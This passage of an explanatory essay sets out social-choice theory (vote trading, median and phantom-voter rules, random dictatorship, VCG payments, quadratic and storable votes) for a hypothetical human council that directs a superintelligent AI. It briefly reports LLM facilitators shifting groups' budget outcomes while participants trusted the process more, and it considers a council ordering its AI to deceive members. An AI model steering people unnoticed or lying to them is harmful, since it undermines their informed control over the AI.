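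Legislators tended to vote with the majority of their connections, even after the researchers allowed for the influence of party, state and committee colleagues. The estimated influence of these connections was about 55 times as large when a vote mattered neither to the party nor to the legislator's own main policy area as when it mattered to both. We would expect this if legislators trade away votes they don't need. The ratio probably overstates the difference, because it compares standardised figures, which also shrink when a situation is rare. Legislators might also copy a trusted friend on subjects they know little about, which would produce much the same pattern.

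Battaglini and colleagues found no sign that trading helped legislators pass their own bills. It did predict promotion, both for those who gave support and for those who received it. Council members might likewise trade votes for loyalty and offices instead of other votes, and researchers who looked only for matched pairs of orders would miss these exchanges.

Deals are easier to see in the European Union, where the Parliament and the governments in the Council negotiate over the same laws. *Package Deals in EU Legislative Politics* (2013) covers all 1,465 legislative proposals completed between May 1999 and April 2007, which contained 2,369 issues. The Parliament used package deals to gain influence over some of the EU's most expensive policies. Such deals depended on whether a proposal handed out benefits and how urgent it was. The voting rule also seems to matter. *Institutional Arrangements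 and Logrolling* (Aksoy, 2012) found that negotiators changed their positions less often when a law needed unanimity than when a majority was enough.

The committee that chooses World Heritage Sites is closer in size to a council. It has 21 member states, and experts advise it on each nomination. In *The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making*, Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues compared the experts' advice with the committee's decisions on 290 nominations from 2003 to 2012. The experts recommended 159 sites for listing, and the committee listed 154 of them. It also listed 59 of the 131 sites the experts wanted to send back or reject. It was harsher than the experts only seven times.

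Listing a site brings one country prestige and tourists, while any harm to the list's reputation falls on everyone, so the incentives resemble those of P, Q and R. But the figures don't show that members traded. The committee usually decides by consensus, and diplomats might be generous to one another because refusing is unpleasant.

Some blockchain organisations have open markets for votes. Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets token holders vote on which of its trading pools receive newly issued tokens. Services such as Votium let projects pay people for those votes, and software distributes the money. In April 2025, a buyer used a service called LobbyFi to rent about 19 million votes in an election to a committee of Arbitrum, another blockchain organisation. The buyer paid 5 ether, then about $10,000, for the votes of tokens worth more than $6 million. Since LobbyFi controlled the votes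 it sold, the buyer didn't have to trust the original holders to vote as promised.

Theorists have studied buying votes for money separately from trading votes for votes. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) models a market for votes on one question and shows that any trade ends with a single person controlling the decision. In a large enough group, this makes people worse off on average than majority voting would. Casella, Palfrey and Turban found, in theory and in experiments, that the minority wins too often in an open market. When the leaders of the two sides arrange the trades, the minority wins too rarely, but the result is still better than without trading.

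### Why promises break, and what an AI could change

A and B have good reason to distrust each other. If they vote on P and Q at the same time, each does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does:

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| A breaks it | A gets 5, B gets −3 | Both get 0 |

Voting on P first doesn't solve the problem, because A would have no reason to support Q once P had passed. B can foresee this and will refuse to vote for P. A deal over a single pair of votes therefore fails unless the members are honest, fear for their reputations or expect to trade votes again.

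Suppose that after each pair of votes there is a chance *s* that A and B will face another pair like this one, and that a single betrayal ends all trading between them. Keeping the promise each time is worth 2 + 2*s* + 2*s*² + …, or 2/(1 − *s*), while breaking it is worth 5 once. Trading can therefore last only if *s* is at least 60%. In a council about to decide who would take part in later votes, *s* might be well below 60%, so promises would be least reliable when the members most needed them.

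People sometimes return favours without being forced to. Casella and Macé describe experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy in which participants voted on one issue after another and could see how everyone had voted. Participants approved one another's issues more often early in the sequence than late, when fewer votes remained in which a favour could be returned. Those who controlled the agenda exploited this by putting their own issues first.

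An obedient AI could remove the need for trust. A could tell it, "Count my vote for Q only if B's vote for P also counts," and B could give the matching instruction. Then neither could cheat, as in Casella and Palfrey's model with paper ballots. The AI could handle conditions involving a dozen members and hundreds of orders just as easily, so trades now too complicated to arrange would become routine.

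Enforcement would make good trades and bad trades equally secure. In the version where each order is worth 8 points, A, B and C could safely pass all three orders and gain 2 points each. In the original version, A and B could lock in their deal before C could break it up. Each member would then have a strong reason to be part of the first pair, so members might race to sign contracts.

C could avoid this loss if the AI also enforced payments. A and B together gain 4 points from the deal and C loses 6, so C could pay them 2.5 points each to abandon it, and all three would be better off. Casella and Macé mention a model by Umberto Grandi and colleagues in which binding promises of side payments help voters sustain efficient outcomes. But A and B could then threaten to pass orders they didn't want, just to get payments from C.

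The AI might only record promises and report who broke them. This would still make trading easier, because a member who cheated one partner would find it harder to attract another. Members could still back out of a deal that turned out to be terrible for everyone else, though doing so would hurt their reputation.

### Open logs, secret ballots and bans

Open logs of members' conversations with the AI, as in *AI 2027*, would expose a secret deal between A and B in time for C to make a counteroffer. They would also stop three pairs from unknowingly making deals that hurt them all. But open records also help traders, because a public roll call lets each partner check that the other kept the bargain (Guerrero and Matter 2016, *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*). A council that wanted less trading might therefore open its discussions but keep its ballots secret.

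Buchanan and Tullock noted that a secret ballot prevents outsiders from telling whether voters have kept their commitments. Secrecy works much less well in a council of three. If P fails, A knows that B broke the promise, because C was always going to vote against it. If six members of a council of eleven have agreed to pass one another's orders and an order loses by one vote, the partners know that someone cheated but not who. Secrecy would also require the AI to refuse to confirm how any member had voted, even at that member's request, because otherwise a partner could demand proof.

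The council could instead forbid conditional promises and order the AI not to enforce them. Members could still trade votes through hints and a habit of returning favours, and only an AI that knew their true preferences could reliably tell a traded vote from a sincere one. A and B could also combine P and Q in one order, which would pass 2–1 on sincere votes without any promises. To prevent this, the council would have to let any member demand separate votes on the parts of an order. These rules would also block the trades that make everyone better off.

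A narrower rule would have the AI enforce a deal only when every member has approved it. C would veto the trade between A and B, and nobody would approve passing all three orders, because each member would lose 1 point. If each order were worth 8 points, all three members could approve the full package and rely on the AI to enforce it. But a single member could block a valuable deal to get better terms, and the other members could still trade informally without the AI's help.

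## Rules that are safe from misreporting, and what they cost

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that never use chance, let at least three orders win, and accept any rankings the members might hold. A council that gives up one of these features can have a strategyproof rule without a dictator, but each such rule requires giving up something else the council might want.

### Two orders and a majority vote

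A majority vote between two orders is strategyproof, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever picks the two.

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977) describes a version that gives no one this power. The members rank all the orders, someone draws two of them at random, and the one that a majority ranked higher wins. A false ranking can change the result only if it reverses the member's true preference between those two orders, and then the member gets the one they like less.

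With A, B and C, each order wins one of the three possible pairs, so each has a one-in-three chance. Suppose someone adds W, an order that puts the chair's office in charge of the reserve. Every member ranks W just below the plain reserve. Of the six possible pairs, settlement and the reserve now win two each, while medicine and W win one each. The council therefore has a one-in-six chance of issuing W, although all three members would rather have the plain reserve. B and C still have a reason to nominate W, because adding it halves medicine's chance and they both prefer W to medicine.

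Drawing two orders from a hat can also exclude a popular one. A Condorcet winner can win only if it is drawn, which happens two times in three with three orders and one time in 25 with fifty. Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's results imply no strategyproof rule for three or more orders can guarantee that a Condorcet winner wins. They therefore require only a minimum probability that it wins.

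### The median of the members' best points

Suppose five members must decide what share of the AI's capacity goes to one project. Their preferences are single-peaked, with ideal shares of 5, 10, 20, 60 and 90 per cent. If the council adopts the mean of the shares they report, honest reports give 37 per cent, but the member who wants 60 can raise the result to 45 by claiming to want 100.

The median is 20, and the same claim doesn't change it. The member who wants 60 can move the median only by claiming to want less than 20, which would make the result worse for them. The members who want 5 and 10 could only push it up, away from what they want, and the member in the middle already has what they want. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with first showing that this rule is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked.

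Coalitions can't gain by misreporting under the median rule either. To raise the result above 20, a coalition needs the help of someone who wants 20 or less, and that member would end up worse off. The same is true of lowering it.

The median belongs to a larger family of rules, which Moulin (1980) described in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. The council adds some fixed reports from imaginary members, known as *phantom voters*, and takes the median of the real and phantom reports together. If a rule asks only for best points, treats all members alike, and never picks a share that everyone would want to move in the same direction, it is strategyproof only if it works this way, with one phantom fewer than there are members. Five members therefore need four phantoms:

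| Phantom reports | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 20 | The ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 10 | The largest share that at least four members would accept as a minimum |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | The most cautious member decides |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | A result closer to the mean |

*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) shows that rules defined by phantoms can also be described by which coalitions are large enough to win. A council worried about a dangerous project can therefore require broad support before giving it a larger share, and still expect honest reports.

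The last row of the table also shows the result when the council uses the mean and everyone exaggerates. The three members who want less than 40 report 0 and the other two report 100, so the mean is 40, and no member can do better by changing only their report. With the phantoms, honest reports also give 40. But the council must fix the phantoms in advance, and members who can guess where their colleagues stand will know which phantoms would help them.

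Sometimes the options lie on a line but members' preferences are not single-peaked. If the AI must build a dangerous facility along a coast, each member may consider their own home the worst site and like other sites better the further away they are. These preferences are called *single-dipped*, and the usual example is choosing where to put a prison. Every member's favourite site is one end of the coast, so choosing the median favourite amounts to a majority vote between the two ends. If two members live at one end and the third lives at the other, the facility is built next to the third, even if all three could have tolerated a site in the middle.

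### Several numbers at once

A council can take a separate median for each of several numbers without rewarding misreporting if the AI can set the numbers independently and each member's best value for one doesn't depend on the others. The second condition fails if, for example, the council is setting the shares of the AI's capacity and of its safety inspections that go to settlement, and B cares most that the two shares match. B would like both to be 50%. A wants 20% of capacity and 10% of inspections to go to settlement, while C wants 20% and 60%. If all three report truthfully, the medians are 20% and 50%. If B claims to want 20% of inspections instead, both medians are 20%, and B gets matching shares.

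The economist Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship when the possible choices span two or more dimensions. The result assumes that members may have any continuous preferences under which a mixture of two equally good choices is never worse than either.

Dividing a resource among three projects is already a two-dimensional question, because two of the shares determine the third. If A wants everything for medicine, B everything for settlement and C everything for the reserve, the median for each project is zero and the AI has no instructions for any of the capacity. Less extreme members have a milder version of the same problem:

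| | Medicine | Settlement | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The medians add up to only 90. If the AI scales them up to 100, each project gets a third. But if A cares mainly about medicine, A can claim to want a division of 90, 0 and 10. This lowers the median for settlement to 10, so the medians add up to 70 and scaling them up gives medicine 43%.

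In 2019, Rupert Freeman and colleagues found a partial remedy that slides the phantoms up or down together until the medians add up to 100. It is strategyproof if members count every misplaced unit equally, whichever project it belongs to. Member A minds a shortfall in medicine more than one elsewhere, so the guarantee doesn't cover A.

### Can discussion put the members on one line?

The median would be more useful if members' preferences became single-peaked after discussion. People who discuss power stations, for example, may come to see coal as cheap and dirty, wind as clean and expensive, and gas as in between. Those who care most about the environment then rank wind, gas, coal, while those who care most about cost rank coal, gas, wind. They still disagree about what to build, but few of them have a reason to put gas last.

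List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this idea with nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people spend a weekend discussing an issue and questioning experts. For each of thirteen issues, they found the line that fitted the most participants and measured the share it fitted. That share rose by an average of ten percentage points. Agreement about the best option did not generally increase, so the participants had mainly come to share a view of what they were disagreeing about.

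The effect depended on how familiar the issue was and how much participants knew by the end (the researchers could measure knowledge for ten of the issues):

| Public attention before the event | Change, all participants | Change, more knowledgeable half | Change, less knowledgeable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as electricity policy | +14.1 points | +20.9 points | +13.3 points |
| Moderate | +11.6 points | +13.0 points | +10.3 points |
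| High, such as the British monarchy | −0.6 points | +8.1 points | −10.6 points |

Council members would know a great deal about questions they had argued over for months, so the rise of 8.1 points is probably the closest guide, though it comes from only three issues and the participants had far less at stake. A small council also needs a much larger share of its members to fit on one line. Any two of A, B and C already do, but that two-thirds share is the lowest possible for three orders if nobody is indifferent. The cycle disappears only if the third member fits too, whereas in a poll of several hundred people, a few who don't fit usually won't cause a cycle.

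Discussion can also make matters worse. In the computer simulations in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021), deliberation tended to create irrational group preferences when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. People who have fought for a seat on such a council may well have that bias.

Even a successful discussion may favour one side, because the members could put the same three orders on different lines:

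| What the line measures | Sequence on the line | Member whose ranking must change | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard the order is to undo | Reserve, medicine, settlement | B | Medicine |
| How soon the AI uses the capacity | Medicine, settlement, reserve | C | Settlement |
| How much people alive today benefit | Medicine, reserve, settlement | A | Reserve |

Each line is reasonable, and the order in the middle of the line always wins. Whoever persuades the council to adopt a particular line therefore has much the same power as a chair who controls the agenda. The members might ask the AI to suggest a line, and current systems already influence groups in ways that participants don't seem to mind.

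Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people divide budgets among charities in groups of three. Each group discussed the budget by text for five minutes, and groups that agreed more had more say over a real donation of $7,200. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement compared with no facilitator, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they found the discussion more inclusive, although measures of who took part did not improve. They also reported more trust in the process under the conditions in which the facilitators shifted the results.

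The facilitators ran on small models from 2025 and had very little time, so a superintelligence could probably do much more to bring a council together. It could also steer the members much further. The experiment measured agreement, not single-peakedness, and nobody seems to have tested whether AI-assisted discussion makes people's preferences single-peaked along a common line.

### A separate vote on each order

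If the AI can carry out several orders at once, the council can hold a yes-or-no vote on each. If members' preferences are separable, each member does best by voting honestly, because a ballot on one order affects only that order.

A council can use a different voting rule for each order. In *Voting by Committees* (1991), Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou consider rules that give each order its own list of winning coalitions, where adding supporters never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. They prove that when preferences are separable, these are the only strategyproof rules that leave every combination of orders possible. A council of ten could therefore require six votes for an order it can reverse and nine for one it can't, without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

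But orders to a superintelligence often interact. Suppose the council votes on whether the AI may expand its factories, whether it may redesign its own chips, and whether human inspectors should leave its sites. Each member has a favourite pair of these orders and thinks all three together would be the worst combination.

| | Expand factories | Redesign chips | Withdraw inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
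| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

The council issues all three orders, although nobody voted for that combination and everybody fears it. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) show that with three proposals, the winner can be whichever of the eight possible combinations receives the fewest votes. They also prove that this is a more general form of Condorcet's paradox. In one of their real examples, from California, no voter was on the winning side of every proposition on a ballot.

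Voters may want an odd mixture of results. Many Americans deliberately vote for different parties for different offices, and Brams and colleagues see nothing paradoxical in a divided government if more voters chose that combination than any other. The council has a problem when it can't tell from its separate tallies whether anyone wanted the combination.

Voting on one order at a time, with each result known before the next vote, would prevent the disaster in this example. Once the AI had permission to expand its factories and redesign its chips, all three members would vote to keep the inspectors. But a council that voted on the inspectors first might well have sent them away, so the result would again depend on the sequence of votes.

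Foresight doesn't always help either. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* examines a series of yes-or-no votes among rational voters who know one another's preferences. With some sets of preferences, the winning combination is near the bottom of every voter's ranking, and almost any other combination would be better for all of them. Changing the order of the votes can't always prevent this.

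The council could vote on whole packages of orders instead. Three orders make eight packages, but twenty make more than a million, and the members would need the AI's help to rank that many. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem would also apply again, because more than two packages could win.

Similar interactions arise when people judge an AI's answers during training. *Aggregation* notes that developers could combine judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately if people's preferences were separable, but a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk.

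Even when preferences are separable, the rule protects the council only from members who act alone, so A and B could still trade their votes on P and Q.

### Random dictatorship

A council may have to choose one order from a long list without being able to assume anything about its members' preferences. It can still get honest ballots with a random dictatorship, in which it draws one ballot at random and issues the order named on it. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome, so each member does best to name their true favourite.

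Gibbard listed this rule among his "unattractive examples", then proved that when members report rankings of three or more orders, no other strategyproof rule respects unanimous wishes. Hylland later proved much the same for reported utilities. The members' chances of being drawn need not be equal. Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a rule that respects unanimous wishes and uses only a little chance, for example to break ties, is either manipulable or dictatorial.

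The lottery can exclude a compromise that every member would prefer to it. Suppose the council adds order V, which divides the capacity three ways, and each member values it at 0.8. On the scales used earlier, a random dictatorship among medicine, settlement and the reserve is worth 0.63 to A and 0.5 each to B and C, so all three would rather have V. But if everyone is honest, V is never chosen, because it is nobody's favourite.

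The members could agree to put V on all three ballots. If B and C keep the agreement, however, A can secretly name medicine and get an average of

⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.8 = 0.87,

which is better than 0.8. B and C have the same temptation. The lottery makes naming one's favourite the best choice whatever the others do, and that includes breaking a promise to compromise. The members would need the AI to enforce their agreement, and it would then be enforcing false ballots.

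Ties cause another difficulty. If the member drawn likes two orders equally, the council can draw a second member to choose between them. This gives no member a reason to misreport, but it sometimes produces a lottery when a different one would make some members better off and none worse off. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of handling ties removes this inefficiency and remains strategyproof.

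A random dictatorship might work quite well for small, reversible decisions. If the AI has three hundred spare days of computing time to assign, A, B and C will each decide about a hundred of them. But a single irreversible order depends on one draw, so the members' influence can't average out.

The danger of an irreversible mistake also grows with each draw. Suppose one member of a council of ten wants an irreversible order that the other nine consider catastrophic. Majority rule would block the order, but a random dictatorship gives it a 10% chance in each vote, and a 65% chance that the AI has carried it out after ten votes.

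A member who wants power can also name "take all further orders from me" as their favourite order. The first draw might then make that member a permanent ruler. The council could exclude such orders, but someone must decide which ones to exclude. If the members vote on this after they know the options, they have a reason to call a rival's favourite too dangerous.

### A lottery that never takes place

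The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to get the benefits of a lottery without holding one. He was addressing moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. You imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote believing that an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, but the option with the most votes always wins.

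Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the idea with Kira, who is choosing her dinner. Forty of her 100 delegates represent a theory that considers only human welfare, and they favour pork pie. The other 60 strongly oppose pork, and ten of them also strongly oppose clams. Nobody strongly objects to lentil curry. In an ordinary vote, a majority could ignore everyone else, but a lottery gives even a small group some chance of winning, so every group has a reason to bargain with the others. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry.

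Suppose six members of a council of ten want X and four want Y. Each side values its favourite at 1, the other side's at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. If they expect a lottery weighted by votes, sticking to X is worth 0.6 on average to the six and sticking to Y is worth 0.4 to the four, so both sides would accept the compromise. But if the six know that the option with the most votes wins, they can get 1 by voting for X and have no reason to bargain.

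Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real delegates would see through the pretence of a lottery, at least over time. If the council split 6–4 in ten votes and the larger side won them all, members would have good reason to be suspicious, because a real lottery would produce that result less than 1% of the time. Members with a superintelligent adviser could also ask it how the rule worked. To keep up the deception, the council would have to order the AI to lie to them, and whoever gave that order would know the truth and could vote accordingly.

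An informed council could hold a real lottery some of the time and let the largest vote win otherwise. In the 6–4 example, the six would prefer the compromise only if the lottery took place more than half the time. The council would then run most of the risk that Bostrom meant his device to avoid.

The council could also have the AI simulate the negotiation, giving each member a delegate who believes the lottery is real. The members would know it isn't, but their delegates would do the bargaining. The members would still tell the AI what their delegates should want, and those instructions would serve as ballots. If the simulation involved no randomness, Gibbard's theorem on manipulation would apply to them. For example, one of the four members might claim to find the compromise almost as bad as X so that their delegate would hold out for something closer to Y.

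## Vote budgets, payments and quotas across many orders

A random dictatorship gets honest ballots by ignoring how much members care about an order. If a rule takes this into account, members have a reason to exaggerate. The council could discourage exaggeration by requiring members to give something up to get their way, which they will do only when an order matters enough to them.

### Paying for the harm to others

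The best-known rule of this kind is the *pivotal mechanism*, which economists also call the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Each member states what each order is worth to them in some currency, and the order with the highest total wins. A member whose stated values change the result pays an amount equal to the loss that the change imposes on everyone else.

Suppose the options are X and Y. A and B each value Y at 10 and X at 0, while C values X at 50 and Y at 0. If everyone reports honestly, X wins by 50 to 20. Without C's report, Y would have won and been worth a total of 20 to A and B, so C pays 20 and is still 30 better off.

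C can't gain by lying because C's report affects only whether C buys X, and the price is 20 either way. If X were worth just 15 to C, claiming 25 would still win, but C would pay 20 for something worth 15. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes members could have any preferences over outcomes, and here every outcome includes a payment that members would rather keep small.

The mechanism also deters the lie that C told earlier, when C made medicine win by claiming to value it at 0.95. A and B together value medicine at 1 and settlement at 1.9, so C would have to pay the difference of 0.9. C really values medicine at only 0.5, so it would end up 0.4 worse off than with settlement.

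Two liars can easily defeat the mechanism. Suppose A and B in the first example both claim that Y is worth 100 to them. Y wins by 200 to 50. Without A's report, Y would still have won by 100 to 50, so A didn't change the outcome and pays nothing. The same is true of B. C loses an order worth 50, and A and B get one worth 20 to them.

With this deal, unlike a vote trade, A and B don't need to trust each other, because neither could do better by breaking it. No limit on claims would help C either, because A and B could each claim the maximum, and C alone couldn't claim more than either of them.

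Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, regards this vulnerability to collusion as perhaps the mechanism's most severe defect. He adds that groups have almost never used the mechanism for collective choices and that its first laboratory experiments went disastrously. Weyl was promoting a rival rule, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on his judgment.

### Money that nobody may keep

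The council also has to decide what to do with the 20 that C pays. If A and B share it, A has a new reason to lie. By claiming that Y is worth 35, A raises C's payment to 45 without changing the result, and A's share rises from 10 to 22.5.

A rebate is safe only if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report, and safe rebates can't always add up to what the members paid. Two members are enough to show this. One wants X and the other wants Y, and whoever values their option more wins and pays the other's value. If each value is either 1 or 2, the payment is 2 when both values are 2 and 1 otherwise.

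The rebates when both members' values are 1, plus those when both are 2, should total 3. The rebates in the two mixed cases, where one value is 1 and the other is 2, should total 2. But each member's rebate can depend only on the other's value, so both totals are sums of the same four rebates and can't differ.

The council must therefore sometimes destroy part of the money or give it to outsiders. Weyl warns that the loss can exceed what the mechanism gains over an ordinary majority vote. Gifts to outsiders also cause trouble if members care who gets them, because a member who likes the recipient minds paying less.

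Money is an odd form of payment for people who command a superintelligence. If the AI can make almost anything they might buy, a billion dollars may mean little to them, and the member who cares least about wealth would pay most readily and so get their way most often. The council could charge computing capacity instead, which would stay scarce for longer, but it would then be destroying some of what it was arguing about.

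Influence over later orders is scarce even in a rich council, because one member can have more only if another has less. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) describe storable votes, which members can save for later decisions, as a kind of fiat money. When one member spends a vote, everyone else's remaining votes count for more, so spending transfers influence rather than destroying it.

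### Quadratic voting

*Quadratic voting* lets members buy votes for or against an order at a price equal to the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1 and five cost 25. Lalley and Weyl (2014) explain in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that a member keeps buying until the cost of a little more voting power equals its benefit, which is the value of winning multiplied by the chance that the extra power changes the result. With a quadratic price, that cost rises in proportion to the votes already bought. If every member has the same chance of changing the result with a little more power, members buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with more at stake wins.

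Only quadratic pricing, where votes cost the square of their number, leads members to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If votes cost the cube of their number, a member who cared four times as much as another would buy only twice as many. If each vote cost the same, the member who cared most would keep buying until the other members' votes no longer affected the outcome.

The weak point is the assumption that an extra vote has the same chance of changing the outcome for everyone. This can fail completely in a council of three whose members know one another's values and buy votes at the same moment. Whoever loses would rather have bought no votes. But if the losers buy none, the winner needs only a tiny fraction of a vote, and a loser could then have won cheaply. No set of purchases is stable, so the members have to guess what the others will buy, and the side with less at stake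 may win.

Lalley and Weyl assume instead that members know only how values are distributed. They prove that the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The chance that a vote changes the outcome still isn't quite the same for every member. When one side is stronger on average, an occasional extremist on the other side buys enough votes to overrule everyone else. The probability that a group contains such a person falls roughly in inverse proportion to its size. The result is reassuring for a million voters, but the proof gives no useful guarantee for a council of ten.

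In *One man, one bid*, Goeree and Zhang (2017) return the money by giving each voter the average of what the others paid, so nothing is left over. Voters can't change their own refund by buying more or fewer votes, because each payment depends only on the payer's own purchases. Their version is also fully efficient only in the limit of a large group.

Collusion costs something under quadratic voting, which is an improvement. Weyl calculates that *M* colluders buy *M* times as many votes as they would separately, because each counts the benefit to the others. Suppose A and B each spend the full 10 that Y is worth to them. That buys about 3.2 votes each, or 6.3 together, and C would have to spend 40 to match them. If X is worth 50 to C, C can afford to win. If it is worth 30, A and B can outbid C, although Y is worth only 20 to them in total.

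Even a large electorate may be vulnerable to collusion. Weyl roughly estimates that three to seven well-placed people could spoil a statewide vote in California if nobody suspected them. He thinks that if other voters did suspect collusion, they would buy more votes, and the colluders would then need about a thousand people. A council is too small to have a thousand colluders, but it also has no wider public to outvote a small group of colluders.

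Lalley and Weyl's later paper, *Quadratic Voting* (2018), describes voters spending "voice credits" instead of money. A member with 100 credits for a series of orders could cast ten votes on one order, or five votes on each of four. This suits a rich council better, but the quadratic rule now rewards vote trading. Suppose A cares only about order P and B only about order Q. If each spends all their credits on their own order, each order gets 10 votes. If each puts 50 credits into both orders, each order gets about 14. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) explores further ways to collude.

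### Storable votes

A simpler budget deducts the same amount for every vote. In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposes giving committee members one vote at each meeting, which they may save for a later one. Each decision goes to the side that casts more votes. Her example was the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, whose members vote on interest rates every month.

With two members and two decisions, each member's best strategy is to save the first vote if the first question matters less to them than an average question would, and to cast it otherwise. Members win more often on the questions they care about, and Casella proves that two members both expect to be better off than under ordinary voting, however many decisions the series contains.

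The proof doesn't extend to three members. Suppose each has one regular vote on each of two orders, plus two bonus votes to use on either. A and B use their bonus votes on the first order, and C saves both. On the second order, C has three votes and A and B have two between them, so C decides it alone, even if the others care about it far more.

Casella and colleagues calculated how well the system should work when members' values are random and independent. In the table, 0 means tossing a coin whenever the members disagree, and 100 means always choosing the side with more at stake.

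| Members | Ordinary votes | Storable votes, two decisions | Storable votes, three decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 53 |
| 3 | 86 | 80–83 | 81 |
| 4 | 73 | 83 | 85 |
| 5 | 88 | 86 | 86 |
| 6 | 81 | 87 | 86 |
| 7 | 89 | 88 | 86 |

Storable votes help even-sized councils, largely because they break ties in favour of the members who care more. In small odd-sized councils, they do slight harm over a short series of decisions. Casella's earlier calculations for three members suggest the harm turns into a gain over a longer series if strong preferences are uncommon. With two decisions, members of an odd-sized council might also settle into spreading their votes evenly, which amounts to ordinary voting.

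The experiment tested these predictions on more than 180 students at two Californian universities. A computer gave each student a random value for each proposal, and the students earned money when decisions went their way. Compared with ordinary votes, storable votes raised the score by 38 points in groups of two and 4 points in groups of six, and lowered it by 3 points in groups of three. Few students used exactly the right thresholds, but nearly all cast more votes when they had more at stake, which was enough to bring the results close to the theory.

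The students had little chance to collude because they sat behind partitions and changed groups after every round, but council members would have many chances. In the earlier example of orders P and Q, A and B each badly want one order that the other two members oppose. If A and B each cast three votes for their own order and their one remaining vote against the other's, C can defeat one order by adding three votes against it. If A and B instead cast that remaining vote for each other's order, both orders have four votes and C can't stop either.

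Storable votes also give a permanent minority some influence. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) found in theory and experiments that a minority wins occasionally, typically when it cares a great deal and the majority cares little. The four members who keep losing 6–4 would have a reason to keep taking part in the council.

### A quota of strong claims

Members can still pile up saved votes and spend them badly at the end. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, remove that freedom. Their method works like this:

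1. Work out how often each member can be expected to hold each possible preference, such as "strongly for" or "weakly against".
2. Give each member a quota for each kind of report that matches those expectations.
3. Have the members report on every order, using up their quotas exactly.
4. Treat the reports as true, and choose the best order in each case by whatever efficient standard the council has adopted.

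Members can claim to care strongly about only a limited number of orders. A member who lies about one order must therefore lie about another, and the standard already gives members the most help on the orders they say they care about most.

Suppose A and B must decide on two proposals. Each supports or opposes each proposal with a strength of 1 or 2, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each must label one proposal strong and the other weak. When they disagree on a proposal, whoever labeled it strong wins, and a coin toss decides if their labels match. Now suppose they disagree on both proposals and A cares more about the first. A doesn't know which proposal B will label strong.

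| A's report | Chance of winning the first (worth 2) | Chance of winning the second (worth 1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 25% | 1.75 |
| Labels swapped | 25% | 75% | 1.25 |

A does best by being honest, whatever tactics B uses. The result is imperfect because a member who cares strongly about both decisions has to call one of them weak. When the two members disagree and one cares more, separate votes with ties settled by coin toss favour the member who cares less half the time. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that linking just two decisions cuts this to a quarter.

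The forced lies become rarer as the decisions multiply, because a long series is more likely to match the expected frequencies. If members care strongly about half of all orders on average, the share of orders on which a fully cooperative member has to misstate their strength of feeling is:

| Orders linked | Average share of forced lies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works for any efficient standard, with any finite number of options. As the series grows, a member who is as truthful as the quotas allow gets close to the benefit the standard would give them, whatever the others do. The gain from any other strategy shrinks to zero. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the paper, but the theorem still holds.

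A council that issues thousands of routine orders is close to the case the theorem describes. Its AI might ask every day which laboratory gets spare computing time or which site the inspectors should visit first. These questions are similar, no single answer matters much, and the council can tell from past records how often members feel strongly. The decisions can be spread over time, as long as members care nearly as much about later ones as about the next.

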